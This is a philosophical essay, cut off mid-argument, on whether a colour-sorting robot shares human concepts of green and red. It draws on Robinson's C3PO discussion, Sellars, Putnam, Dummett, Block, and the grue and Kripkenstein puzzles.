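# Whether a robot that uses colour words as people do shares human concepts

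## The imagined robot and the terms of the question

Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether a machine that uses words correctly also has the concepts that people express with those words. Colour words make a convenient case because they describe things anyone can point at. Imagine a robot with a camera, a speaker and two arms. It puts tomatoes in the crate for red things and limes in the crate for green ones. When asked what colour the door is, it turns its camera to the door and answers correctly. When told to fetch the green cup, it does. It can also say, with nothing in view, that grass is usually green, that a green tomato is probably unripe, and that no surface is red and green all over at the same time. When odd lighting misleads it, it looks again in daylight and corrects itself, as a person would.

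The philosopher Bill Robinson described a machine of this general kind in the National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot*, a 2011 essay on which a dozen or so colleagues commented. His model was C3PO, the talking robot of the Star Wars films. It has detectors, which carry information about its surroundings, and motors. Everything that connects them is inside its casing. This matters because if a person told the robot what to say by telephone, its answers would show that person's grasp of colour, not the robot's. The colour-naming robot imagined here also works on its own. The question is whether it has the concepts of green and red that people have, and whether anything it does could show that it has them.

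### Concepts, and what it takes to share one

In *Concepts*, their survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margolis and Laurence (2023) call concepts "the building blocks of thoughts". The concept of green, for example, is part of the thought that the leaf is green, the thought that the door isn't green, and the wish for a green coat. A thinker uses a concept to think of things as being of a kind, such as green things. To possess a concept is to be able to think thoughts that contain it, and two thinkers share a concept when they both possess it.

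Beyond that, there is little agreement about what a concept is. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), psychologists tend to use "concept" for something inside the mind or brain, such as an image or a stereotype, while logicians tend to use it for sets of real and possible objects. Philosophers of mind have also proposed that concepts are rules of inference or abilities to tell things apart, among other things.

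The extension of a word or concept is everything it applies to, so the extension of "green" includes limes, most leaves and some doors. The content of a word or concept is what it represents about the world. Two concepts can have the same extension but different content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which apply to the same creatures but don't mean the same thing. Similarly, in a garden where everything green contains chlorophyll and everything with chlorophyll is green, a chlorophyll detector and a person looking for green things will pick out the same items. If somebody brings in a can of green paint, only the person will pick it out.

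Some philosophers distinguish concepts even more finely. Christopher Peacocke, whose test Margolis and Laurence quote, counts two concepts as distinct if and only if swapping one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. The thought that green is green is uninformative, for example, but the thought that green is the colour of light with a wavelength of about 530 nanometres may well be informative. By this test, a robot that thought of green only as a band of wavelengths would have a different concept from the ordinary human one, even if it never disagreed with people about which things were green.

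People can share a concept and still differ a good deal. Suppose a botanist and a five-year-old sort the same hundred leaves by colour and agree on every one. The botanist knows which wavelengths chlorophyll absorbs and finds green restful. The child knows that grass and frogs are green, and the colour reminds him of spinach. Most people would still credit both with the concept of green, and with good reason, because if they disagreed over a yellowish leaf, they would be disagreeing about the same thing. Eric Kraemer, in his comment on the National Humanities Center essay, pointed out that human sensations vary too. Blind and deaf people lack some sensations that most others have, and people with synaesthesia, for whom a sound may come with a colour, have extra ones.

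Margolis and Laurence describe a problem for theories on which a concept gets its content from its place in a person's whole body of beliefs. No two people have all the same beliefs, so these theories make it hard to explain how any two people share a concept, or how one person keeps the same concept from year to year. An account of sharing has to say how much, and in what ways, two thinkers can differ and still share a concept. A robot will differ from both the botanist and the child in far more ways than they differ from each other.

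### Saying "green" on purpose, and meaning green

It is natural to say that the robot uses "green" intentionally, but "intentionally" has two senses. In ordinary speech it means on purpose. The robot drops a tomato in the red crate on purpose if the move serves one of its goals, but not if a motor slips. Philosophers also use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, which a belief about grass, a portrait of a dog and the word "red" all have. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental states, and only mental states, have it. Intending is only one state with intentionality in this sense; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists beliefs, hopes, love and hatred.

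A singer may learn a Georgian song by ear and pronounce every word on purpose without knowing what any of the words means. Her intention is about the sounds she wants to produce, but she isn't using the words to tell anyone anything. Similarly, a critic could accept that the robot says "green" on purpose but still doubt that it means that something is green.

### What counts as behaviour

"Behaviour" in the narrow sense is what the robot actually said and did, such as sorting 500 objects, 498 of them correctly. The broad sense also includes the robot's behavioural dispositions, meaning what it would do in each possible circumstance, including those that never arise. Even if nobody ever shows the robot a green violin, there is still a fact about what it would call one.

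A system's success on past questions can be a poor guide to how it would answer others. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a finite table of measurements, and the other computes it from Newton's laws. On one test, the table gets 83 per cent of the answers right and the formula only 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. But only the formula can give an answer for a time that is missing from the table.

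Some writers would add the robot's history of learning. Two robots could have the same dispositions today even if one learned its colour words from people who pointed at things and a technician copied the finished settings into the other. Chen and colleagues give a case where history seems to matter, in which an image-recognition system sorts a picture into "class 949". On a historical view, that label is about strawberries because the system was trained on pictures of strawberries and the people who labelled them were referring to strawberries. Grounding is the usual name for a connection between words and the things they are about, whether it runs through perception, action or other speakers.

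People can also disagree about what behaviour proves. A machine's performance may constitute understanding, as scoring more goals than the other side constitutes winning a football match, or it may only be evidence of understanding, as a fever is evidence of an infection. Chen and colleagues draw this distinction. If performance is only evidence, its value depends on background assumptions. A high mark in the bar examination is a good sign in a law graduate, since people who earn one usually have relevant experience and can apply what they know to new cases. A language model, an AI system trained to predict text (sometimes together with images), may earn the same mark without either. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk that has not been peer reviewed, goes further and suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any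 natural intelligence. If so, tests designed for children, animals or patients with brain injuries may need reinterpreting before anyone applies them to a machine.

The best-known proposal for judging a machine by its behaviour is the Turing test. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the usual version today, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He gave this figure as a forecast, though people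 often quote it as the pass mark.

Language models now do well at the game. *Who are you?* (2026) cites experiments by Jones and Bergen in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games when it was instructed to play a persona, though the effect depended heavily on the instructions. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish, in games that volunteers played online in May 2026.

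For colour words, however, the test leaves out half of what the imagined robot does. Turing's rules allow only typed text, and the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations", so a machine might talk convincingly about tomatoes and be unable to pick out a red one. The robot has to do both, though it doesn't have to pass for a human being and can admit to being a robot. Near the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing considered a machine closer to this robot. He suggested that one might give it the best sense organs money can buy and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing things out and naming them.

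### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Discussions of talking machines easily confuse four questions: whether the robot's words mean anything, whether they mean anything to the robot itself, whether they mean what they do when people use them, and whether the robot feels anything. Answering yes to one does not necessarily mean answering yes to the others.

It takes little for words to mean something. A robot that said "red" at random would only be making noises, but a digital sign that warns of congestion ahead means something, and drivers who ignore it will lose time. Thomas Kapitan, another commentator on the National Humanities Center essay, used such signs to show that words can be meaningful without coming from something that understands them. We take the signs seriously, but nobody supposes that they understand traffic. Philosophers call this kind of meaning derived, because it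 is supplied by the people who put up the sign and those who read it.

Whether "green" means anything to the robot is therefore a separate question. Paula Droege argued in the same National Humanities Center discussion that second-hand meanings are not genuine, and that the robot must be able to acquire meaning for itself. She suggested that it could do this by checking its actions against its goals and responding to its mistakes. Robinson agreed that a robot needs such checks but thought a good enough program could supply them.

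Even if the robot means something by its words, it might not mean what people mean. If its camera also picks up infrared light, it may call tomatoes, fire engines and hot black stove plates "red". Its word would have a use, and perhaps a meaning for the robot, but it would apply to a different set of things from ours. A robot could also use a different word from ours for the same thing. Droege observed that if C3PO consistently called Luke "Hans", we could reasonably conclude that "Hans" was its name for Luke.

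A sensation is a felt experience, such as seeing red or being in pain, and detecting something doesn't require one. A thermostat detects that the house has cooled and turns on the heating, but, as Robinson remarked in the National Humanities Center essay, no one thinks it suffers from the cold. He concluded that a robot without sensations could understand "sick bay" perfectly well but could not fully understand "pain". Colour words are hard to classify this way, because "green" describes things in the world, like leaves and doors, yet in his replies Robinson listed colours with pain and nausea among the qualities that come with sensations.

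His commentators doubted that feeling and the other abilities separate so neatly. Jacob Berger imagined a robot that tells red things from green ones as finely as we do and reports, meaningfully, "I see the red things". He saw no independent reason to deny that it has a conscious sensation of red. Robinson answered that a device can report differences it has detected without feeling anything, which seems right as a point of logic. David Rosenthal made the more practical point that sensation probably came long before thought in animal evolution, and that engineers may find they can't build a thinking robot without building a sensing one. The answers would then be linked in practice, although the questions would remain distinct.

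### Rival accounts of having a concept

Whether the robot shares human concepts depends a good deal on what it is to have a concept. On the abilities view, which owes much to Ludwig Wittgenstein's suspicion of inner representations, concepts are abilities. Margolis and Laurence give the example of the concept of a cat, which might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. In this sense, a robot that sorts limes from tomatoes and infers that a green tomato is unripe has most, if not all, of the concept of green.

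Other philosophers identify a concept by its conceptual role, the part it plays in perception, inference and action. Someone who sees a leaf judges that it is green, infers that it is not red all over, and reaches for it when asked for something green. On this view, whether the robot shares the human concept depends on how much of that role it must reproduce. Finding green restful might be part of the role, or it might be incidental, like the child's thoughts of spinach.

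In cognitive science, the standard view is that concepts are mental representations, which carry content much as words do. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts*, researchers who study animal minds use a similar idea when they ask whether an animal's responses extend to a whole category and whether representations drive those responses. On this view, the robot needs an inner state with the right content, and its sorting is at best evidence that it has one. There is a further dispute about what gives the state its content. Externalists hold that what a thinker's concepts are about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or language community, so two machines with identical circuits could in principle have different concepts.

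Finally, one may hold that having the concept of green requires being able to recognise green from experience by the way it looks. Older empiricists such as David Hume made the stronger claim that all concepts derive from sensations. If either view is correct and the robot feels nothing, it lacks the human concept, however well it sorts by colour. Chen and colleagues mention a milder possibility, using love as their example. Perhaps only someone who has felt love can form an adequate inner model of it, but understanding love consists in having the model rather than the feeling. If colour works the same way, people would acquire the concept of green through sensation, but it would remain open whether a machine could acquire it another way.

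## The argument that using colour words as people do is enough

A nursery teacher who hears a child name the colours of twenty new crayons, and correct himself over the olive one, will conclude that he has the concept of green. She doesn't need to examine his brain first. The simplest argument for crediting the imagined robot with human colour concepts applies her standard to a machine:

1. The robot uses the words "green" and "red" intentionally.
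2. It uses them as people do.
3. Whoever uses a word intentionally, and as people do, has the concept that people express by it.
4. So the robot has the concepts that people express by "green" and "red".

The conclusion follows from the three premises. The first two seem to follow from the description of the robot. Hardly anyone would dispute the third for people, but the word "whoever" makes it cover machines too, so it needs a theory to support it.

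The wording is a reconstruction, since the philosophers who come closest to the argument mostly had other examples in mind. For instance, William Lycan's 2009 essay about an android that behaves just like a human being drew a long discussion at the National Humanities Center, but the contributors argued about whether the android would feel anything, not whether its use of "green" and "red" would show that it had those concepts. Support for the third premise comes from work on what gives words their meaning.

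### How a network can give a word its meaning

Robinson made the case most directly in his National Humanities Center essay on C3PO. If C3PO called everyone "Luke", or announced at random moments that it had reached the sick bay, we would dismiss its words as noises. But in the films, its reports match what it detects. When it says it is going to the sick bay, it goes there, unless it is deceiving the enemy. We would act on what such a robot told us, and ignoring it would do us serious harm.

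Robinson argued that words get their meanings from their place in a complex network. The network links words to the things that affect a speaker's detectors and to the speaker's reports of those things, as well as to arguments, statements of intention and actions. On this view, C3PO's words are meaningful to the extent that they play the same roles as ours, and if it responds to a remark just as people would, it has understood the remark. Robinson made an exception for sensation words such as "pain".

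Robinson illustrated the idea with a comparison from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. A rook in chess usually looks like a castle tower, but a bottle cap would do just as well if the players could tell it from the other pieces. It is a rook because of the moves the rules allow it, in a game where the other pieces have their own permitted moves, and not because of what it is made of. Similarly, "green" is a colour word because of how speakers use it, so a robot with a tinny voice and a strange accent can still use it as one. Robinson acknowledged that the rules of language are richer than those of chess because they also connect words to things and actions. For example, a speaker should say "I am in the sick bay" only when in it.

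The chess comparison explains how a noise can be a word, but chess has players as well as pieces, and the pieces don't understand the game. A critic could accept that the robot's "green" is a proper piece in our language and still regard the robot as the board rather than a player. Robinson's requirement that everything connecting the robot's detectors to its actions be inside the robot helps answer this objection. It means that the robot chooses its own moves, in the sense that no hidden person chooses them for it. We say that a computer plays chess when it picks its moves in this way, whatever else we deny it. The comparison doesn't settle whether the robot also understands what it is doing.

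Robinson expected another objection, that nothing feels any way to a robot without sensations, so it never feels to the robot as if it means what it says. He replied that people are free to use "means what it says" in a way that requires feelings, but that this doesn't affect what gives words their meanings. That seems right about most words. A sentence about the location of the sick bay, for example, doesn't become clearer because the speaker feels that they mean it.

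Robinson was writing about meaning and understanding, so the argument needs a further step to reach concepts. That step is easy for anyone who identifies a concept by its conceptual role. On this account, if "green" plays the same part in the robot's perception, inference and action as in ours, the robot has our concept. Someone who thinks the concept of green requires recognising green by how it looks in experience can accept everything Robinson wrote about the network and still reject the third premise.

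### What a parrot and a sorting machine lack

Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that reliably responding to green things with the word "green" is not enough to have the concept of green. If it were, a parrot trained to say "green" whenever someone holds up a lime would have the concept, and so would a sorting machine that flashes the word for every unripe tomato and hardly ever makes a mistake. He held that a person who reports that something is green must be able to do many other things with the word, including telling when conditions are good enough for judging colours by eye.

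Berger made a similar point about heat in his comment on Robinson's essay. He imagined a thermostat that announces every change of temperature. Its announcements come at the right times, but they aren't meaningful speech, because they connect with almost nothing else it does. Robinson observed that young children sometimes repeat a string of words without understanding it, or use the words only as a signal. We credit them with understanding once they can also cope with some new sentences and situations involving those words.

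Human infants respond to colours by category long before they can talk. The philosopher Ned Block has argued that they perceive colour categories without using concepts of those categories. *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* challenges his argument, so the evidence from infants doesn't establish that sorting colours is possible without having colour concepts. But the dispute would make no sense if the two were obviously the same thing.

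What more does it take? The word "green" has several connections that the robot must get right, and some seem more important than others.

First, the robot has to treat "green" as a colour word, one that answers "What colour is it?" and not "What shape is it?" or "How heavy is it?" If someone says the door isn't really green, the robot should normally expect it to be some other colour. The sorting machine does none of this. Its designers could replace the word "green" on its display with "unripe" or "left-hand chute", and it would work exactly as before.

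Being green also excludes being red in the same place. If somebody tells the robot that a ball in a closed box is green all over, it should conclude without looking that the ball isn't red all over. If it wants something that is red all over, it should look elsewhere. It should also recognise that the ball could have been green with red spots. People don't discover this exclusion by surveying many balls, and it is hard to say what kind of truth it is. Wittgenstein wrote about the logic of colour concepts in the *Tractatus* and returned to it for the rest of his life. Lugg (2025), in *Wittgenstein on Colour, 1916–1950*, traces that work and defends his treatment of why colours exclude one another. The robot needs to draw the inference, but it doesn't need a theory of why colours exclude one another, any more than the child with the crayons does.

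Using colour words as people do also means allowing for odd lighting. Sellars told a story about John, who sells neckties and has only ever seen them in normal light. When his shop gets electric lighting, he offers a customer a tie he takes to be green. The customer takes him outside, where John sees that it is blue. At first he thinks the tie was green indoors and has changed. He has to learn that ties don't change colour when they are taken outside, and that in the shop he should say only that the tie looks green. According to Sellars, a speaker can't master "looks green" without already having the concept of being green, and having that concept involves knowing where to take a tie to find out what colour it is.

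Sellars went further and required a speaker who reports that something is green to know that such reports are reliable signs of green things in normal conditions. A four-year-old may know to take a crayon to the window to check its colour without having any opinion about how reliable his reports are. If the robot needs this knowledge, so does the child, and the teacher has credited him with too much. It seems more reasonable to require only that the robot, like the child, can check a doubtful colour in better light and withdraw its first answer if it was wrong.

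The other connections depend on particular facts and customs. A green tomato is probably unripe, but a green apple may be ready to eat, so the robot can't treat "green" as another word for "unripe". At a traffic light, green means that drivers may go, and a robot that could state this rule but still drove through on red would be missing a link between the word and action. Yet the fourteenth-century poet who wrote *Sir Gawain and the Green Knight* had the concept of green, though he had surely never seen a tomato or a traffic light. A robot could also have the concept without knowing about either, provided it could learn what they have to do with green when somebody told it.

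### Robots that say "it looked red"

The difference between being a colour and looking it is central to a much earlier discussion of talking robots. In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) imagined a community of machines that speak English and don't know how they are built. When one of them sees something red, it goes into an internal state called "flip-flop 72 is on" (a flip-flop is a circuit that can be in either of two states), and then calls the thing "red". If it discovers that it was wrong, it says that the thing looked red. If it already knows from other evidence that appearances are misleading, it says that the thing looks red but isn't. Like people, it never says that something seems to look red but doesn't really look red.

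Putnam pointed out that "this looks red" and "flip-flop 72 is on" mean different things in the robots' language, although in a normally built robot both are true at the same times. A robot may say that something looks red whenever this switch is on, even if it has never heard of switches, and it can't give reasons for saying so. But it needs evidence and a theory of its own circuits to say that flip-flop 72 is on. Putnam held that an utterance's meaning depends on the rules for constructing and using it, and these rules differ for the two sentences. They differ in the same way for a person's statements about how a tomato looks and about the state of her neurons.

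The robots could talk about tomatoes for centuries before one of them discovered flip-flop 72, the switch that is on when they see red. This is a good answer to the suspicion that a robot's "red" can only name something in its circuits. Putnam joked that, after discovering the switch, the robots would start publishing philosophy papers, just as bad as people's, on whether seeing red was the same thing as having the switch on.

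The philosopher Kurt Baier objected that people and robots make such reports for different reasons. A person says that something looks red because he knows he is having a certain sensation, while the robot's internal state merely causes it to produce the words. Putnam replied that the switch needn't trigger the words directly. Whether the robot speaks can also depend on whether it "understands" the words and "wishes" to tell the others. He used quotation marks because he was claiming that the robot has states that play the parts understanding and wishing play in us, while leaving open whether they are real understanding and wishes.

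### Matching behaviour and matching psychology

Michael Dummett, a British philosopher of language, was less cautious about machines. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block quotes a 1976 remark of his about a Martian who learns a human language and a robot that behaves in all the ways essential to a speaker. Dummett held that we could credit either of them with an implicit grasp of what the language means, as justifiably as we credit a human speaker, "even though their internal mechanisms were entirely different". The third premise follows if an implicit grasp of English includes knowing what "green" means, and if knowing that requires having the concept.

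Block rejects the general view behind this remark, that a system's inner workings matter only so far as they affect what it does or would do, but he thinks it contains some important truth. Suppose we trade with Martians for years, write for their journals and enjoy their films, and then psychologists discover that their minds work quite differently from ours. Perhaps one species reasons directly in the sentences of its language, while the other first translates them into a tidier code. It would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians had never been intelligent. Likewise, if the robot compares each surface with stored samples and we do something else, that difference alone is a poor reason to deny that it has the concept of green.

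Putnam's condition was stricter than Dummett's. Most of his paper concerns robots that have the same psychology as human beings, meaning that they obey the same psychological laws. He stressed that this differs from behaving similarly. Two people may obey the same laws and behave differently, even after similar childhoods, because the laws are only statistical and people differ in the quantities that enter into them. Knowing the laws requires knowing how any member of the species could behave across the widest possible range of conditions. What the robots are made of doesn't matter. Putnam allowed that robots built from different parts could say "I have the sensation of red" and all mean the same thing by it.

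The two conditions give different readings of "as people do". For Dummett, the robot matches us if it would say and do what a competent speaker would. For Putnam, its states would also have to be organised as ours are, so that the same psychology best explains both its conduct and ours. If a defender of the argument chooses Dummett's reading, the second premise is easier to establish, because observers can test it by talking to the robot and handing it things. Choosing Putnam's makes the third premise easier to believe, because it leaves less room for the robot to differ from us in ways that matter.

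Even so, Putnam did not conclude that such a robot, which he called Oscar, would be conscious. He found that neither calling Oscar conscious nor denying it would break a rule of English. He thought the question called for "a decision and not for a discovery", namely whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community. Putnam preferred to admit them, since discriminating against robots for their hard bodies seemed to him no better than discriminating against people for their skin colour. Rogers Albritton, whose comments the *Journal of Philosophy* printed with the paper, thought him "too ready to give robots the vote", though he didn't doubt that people faced with a robot that talked incessantly might helplessly accept it.

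Putnam wrote that a robot can follow rules in some sense, but that whether it follows them in the same sense as a person, or only in an analogous one, depends on whether it is conscious. If a robot's rule-following is only analogous to ours, its concept of green may also be only analogous, so Putnam gives the argument less support than his discussion of rules and meaning first suggests.

A decision also seems unable to settle whether the robot has the concept. We can decide to talk to Oscar as a colleague, but it is hard to see how that could enable it to think that a leaf is green. On Robinson's account no decision is necessary, because the robot's words either fit the network or they don't. Berk, in *Putnam's Problem of the Robot and Extended Minds*, worries that if the matter is ours to decide, we could call even a fork conscious. This is a little unfair to Putnam, whose proposal concerned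 robots with a human psychology, since a fork has no psychology. But it does show that his proposal relied much more on the robots' likeness to human beings than on the decision.

### What "intentionally" can mean

The word "intentionally" in the first premise creates a dilemma. On one reading, using "green" intentionally means using it to say that things are green. Nobody can sincerely say that a leaf is green without being able to think that it is, and having the concept of green consists in being able to think such thoughts. The argument then comes close to assuming its conclusion. Someone who doubts that the robot has the concept of green will doubt, for the same reason, that it uses the word to say that things are green.

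The best reply is to take "intentionally" to mean only that the robot uses the word to say something about the things in front of it, which leaves open what it is saying. The robot with the infrared-sensitive camera, for example, might use "red" to mean "red or hot". The premise that our robot uses the word as people do then rules out such interpretations, because our robot would withdraw the word from a hot black stove plate as firmly as we would.

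Read this way, the argument is not circular, and it has some force against someone who accepts that the robot means something by "green" and uses the word just as we do, but denies that it has our concept. That person should say what else the robot means. The obvious suggestion is a band of wavelengths, but the robot can't mean that if it can wonder which wavelengths green things reflect and find the answer informative. Putnam's robots were in the same position with flip-flop 72. Another critic will say that the robot doesn't mean anything by its words, and this version of the first premise assumes without argument that he is wrong.

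Alternatively, using a word intentionally may mean only producing it on purpose, to serve some goal. If the robot has goals, it does that when it says "green" to get the right cup. But the singer who learned a Georgian song by ear also produced her words on purpose, and she didn't know what any of them meant. On this reading, the first premise is easy to grant but adds very little, so the argument has to depend on the robot's behaviour.

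Thomas Kapitan wrote in his comment on Robinson's essay that competence in a language requires intentions to communicate. If having such intentions only means being internally disposed to behave in certain patterns, it seems engineers could build a robot that has something very like them. But then we need to know how C3PO differs from a cash machine, which also exchanges messages with people but understands none of them. Kapitan asked whether the difference was one of complexity, speed or hardware, or whether we should accept that C3PO merely understands to a greater degree.

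Robinson agreed that a responsible robot must act intentionally, not just accidentally or unthinkingly, but he was suspicious of the idea that it must therefore acquire inner items called intentions. He also rejected the common view that thoughts cause meaningful speech. On his view, C3PO can believe that Luke is in one place while telling the enemy that he is in another, without first forming a silent sentence. David Rosenthal, however, maintained that a robot could talk as C3PO does only if it could think, and only because it was thinking. If Rosenthal is right, the behaviour is excellent evidence that the robot has the concept, but doesn't constitute having it. Both views let a defender of the argument infer the robot's thoughts from its talk, but only Robinson's makes the talk itself enough for intelligence.

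The defender's best reply on the weaker reading is that the robot does far more with its words than anyone could do by rote. The singer knows only one song. She couldn't answer if someone asked her in Georgian whether the second line contradicts the first, or handed her a pepper and asked whether it is the colour mentioned in the chorus. The robot can handle peppers it has never seen and sentences nobody has said before. It seems very unlikely that something could do this consistently without any grasp of what "green" means.

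Robinson and Putnam both excluded robots that only seem to be this flexible. Robinson called a robot's behaviour "canned" if its builders had anticipated every eventuality and provided a movement for each, and he thought such a robot no more interesting than a vacuum cleaner. An ordinary program instead contains rules for combining pieces of information, which can produce sensible responses to situations nobody foresaw. Putnam had the same distinction in mind when he considered the complaint that a robot only plays back behaviour, as a gramophone plays back music. That would be true of a robot with a library of ready-made routines, which could never learn anything its programmer didn't know. But if a robot grows up among people and one day invents a joke, its programmer built the system that came up with the joke but didn't write it.

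The exclusion is sensible, but it creates a problem for the defender. If a canned robot and a flexible one would give the same answers to every question anybody could ask, they would differ in how they produced the answers, and their behaviour wouldn't reveal that difference. Block's reply to Dummett relies on a case of this kind. A defender who shares Robinson's low opinion of canned behaviour has therefore accepted that something besides behaviour matters, unless no canned robot could ever match a flexible one.

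### How much agreement is enough

People often disagree about colours, so using "green" as people do can't require always agreeing with everyone. Byrne and Hilbert (2017) discuss a colour chip that one person, Brit, sees as pure green and another, Mitt, sees as slightly yellowish. On a theory they call relationalism, the chip can really be pure green to Brit and yellowish green to Mitt, just as a substance can be poisonous to one person and harmless to another. Whether or not that theory is true, it would be odd to say that Brit and Mitt have different concepts of green because of one chip, and just as odd to say that a robot lacks the human concept because it agrees with Mitt.

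*A Review of Verbal and Non-Verbal Human-Robot Interactive Communication* (2014) describes a disagreement of this sort between a person and a robot. The person asks for the blue object, meaning a turquoise one on the table. The robot's classifier has learned to treat turquoise as green, so the robot answers that there is no blue object. A person in the robot's place would have noticed that the speaker could not mean anything else on the table, guessed that the speaker counted turquoise as blue, and handed the object over. The review calls for robots that can recover from such misunderstandings by adjusting what they take a word to cover during a conversation.

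The robot failed because it couldn't work through the disagreement over turquoise, not because it called the shade green, as plenty of people would. People who share a concept can usually say what they disagree about and make allowances for each other, and sometimes one persuades the other. Handling a doubtful shade in this way is a better sign of using "green" as people do than classifying the shade as the majority does.

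Disagreements that go beyond borderline cases are more serious. In *Remarks on Colour*, Wittgenstein imagines a tribe of colour-blind people who speak English and have all the English colour words. He thinks they would still not have our colour concepts. They might agree with us that grass is green and blood is red, since they could learn this from hearsay, but they would make mistakes about the colours of unfamiliar things, even when the shades were ordinary. But Wittgenstein also warns against treating every departure from our colour concepts as a defect. He wonders whether there could be people for whom there is a reddish green. If a robot reported one, we might have to consider whether it had a different concept from ours before concluding that it had malfunctioned.

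We can't tell from a percentage whether a robot's use of colour words matches ours closely enough. Suppose two robots each sort 490 of 500 objects as most people would. The first differs from them only on turquoise and olive things, and understands why when people object. The second calls ten ordinary tomatoes green in good light, insists that they are also red all over, and ignores correction. Both score 98%, but only the first has a good claim to use "green" as we do.

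Some robots will fall between these two and be hard to classify. One might sort well and know that green excludes red, yet never learn to distrust coloured lighting. On Robinson's account, words are meaningful to the extent that they play the right roles, so this robot's colour words can be partly meaningful. But according to the argument in premises, the robot either has the human concept or doesn't. A defender of that argument could say that having a concept is also a matter of degree, as we seem to assume when we say that a two-year-old is beginning to understand "green". Otherwise he needs to say which connections are essential. The exclusion of red and the difference between looking green and being green are strong candidates, but links to tomatoes and traffic lights are not, since the *Gawain* poet understood "green" without knowing of either.

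## What correct behaviour leaves undecided

Suppose the robot has every connection a defender could ask for. It has named the colours of thousands of objects as people would, it infers that a ball that is green all over isn't red anywhere, and it checks a necktie in daylight when it is unsure of the colour. A sceptic can still raise two doubts. First, everything the robot has said so far fits many concepts besides green, so it may have one of those instead. Second, even if we knew what the robot would say and do in every possible situation, it might not think about colours, or about anything else.

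### One record of use, many concepts

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the 1950s. Its definition depends on a chosen date, such as 1 January 2030. A thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Nothing has to change colour to be grue. A green lime that somebody is looking at today is grue, and so is a blue chip that lies in a sealed box until February 2030.

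Suppose that by the end of 2029 a technician has shown the robot 1,000 green chips and 1,000 blue ones, and it has called them "green" and "blue" without a mistake. Every chip it called "green" was also grue, and every chip it called "blue" was also what Goodman called bleen, meaning blue and examined before the date, or green and not examined before it. The record therefore fits equally well whether the robot means green or grue by "green". In February the technician opens the sealed box and takes out one green chip and one blue one, both new. If the robot means green, it will call the green chip "green". If it means grue, it will call the blue chip "green" and the green chip "blue", without having changed what it means by either word.

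Goodman argued that whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with. We need a date to define "grue", which can make it seem like a trick, but somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need one to explain our word "green". They would say it applies to things that are grue and examined before 2030, or bleen and not examined before then.

Goodman's puzzle was about prediction. He asked why a drawer full of green emeralds supports the claim that all emeralds are green and not the claim that all emeralds are grue. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke posed a puzzle with the same structure about meaning. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A "bizarre skeptic" objects that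 by "plus" you have always meant quus, a function that gives the same results as addition for smaller numbers and 5 for everything else. She argues that to keep using the word as you always have, you should answer 5.

Kripke's sceptic accepts your arithmetic and allows you perfect knowledge of everything you have done and everything that has gone through your mind. She asks which of these facts made it true that you meant addition by "plus". Citing a rule you learned at school doesn't answer her, because she can reinterpret the words of the rule just as she can reinterpret "plus".

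The same challenge applies to the robot, and it can be made without mentioning a date. Suppose the robot has never judged the colour of anything more than a kilometre wide. Its word "green" may always have meant green for things up to that width and orange for anything wider. If the robot then flies over a forest more than a kilometre wide and says "green", the sceptic will claim that it has misused its own word. We have to find some fact about the robot before the flight that proves her wrong.

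A sceptic can argue that inspecting a robot's program does not settle what the robot means by "green". If the program contains an instruction to say "green" when a surface resembles sample 12, the sceptic will ask what counts as resembling it when the surface is a forest. An engineer might answer that what the circuits do determines what counts. Kripke considered and rejected a similar answer, that a person who adds is in effect an adding machine. Real machines break down, and we can't tell a breakdown from normal working unless we already know what the machine is supposed to do. We would normally ask a robot's designers, but their answer tells us what they meant it to do, which may not be what the robot means.

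W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that speakers' behaviour also leaves undecided what their words refer to. In his best-known example, a linguist is trying to translate the language of an isolated people without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in the life of a rabbit, and the speaker might be talking about any of these. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at the rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as the last one, but only after deciding which of the speaker's words means "the same". Quine thought the linguist could always keep a different translation of "gavagai" by changing the translation of other words to fit.

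When the robot looks at a leaf and says "green", it might similarly be describing the leaf, a momentary stage of the leaf, or the light reaching its camera. We can test for the light by switching off the lamp. If the robot still calls the leaf green in the dark, it isn't talking about light. It is much harder to tell whether the robot means that a leaf is green or that a green leaf-stage is present, since both are true on exactly the same occasions. Inspecting the technician's sealed box would reveal whether the robot meant grue, but not whether it meant leaf-stages. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which of these a speaker means, and if he was right, the robot lacks nothing that people have in this respect.

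### What might make it green and not grue

One natural reply is that we should consider what the robot would say as well as what it has said. If it would call a new green chip "green" in February 2030, it doesn't mean grue by the word, even if somebody scraps it in 2028. On the simplest version of this view, to mean green by "green" is to be disposed to apply the word to green things.

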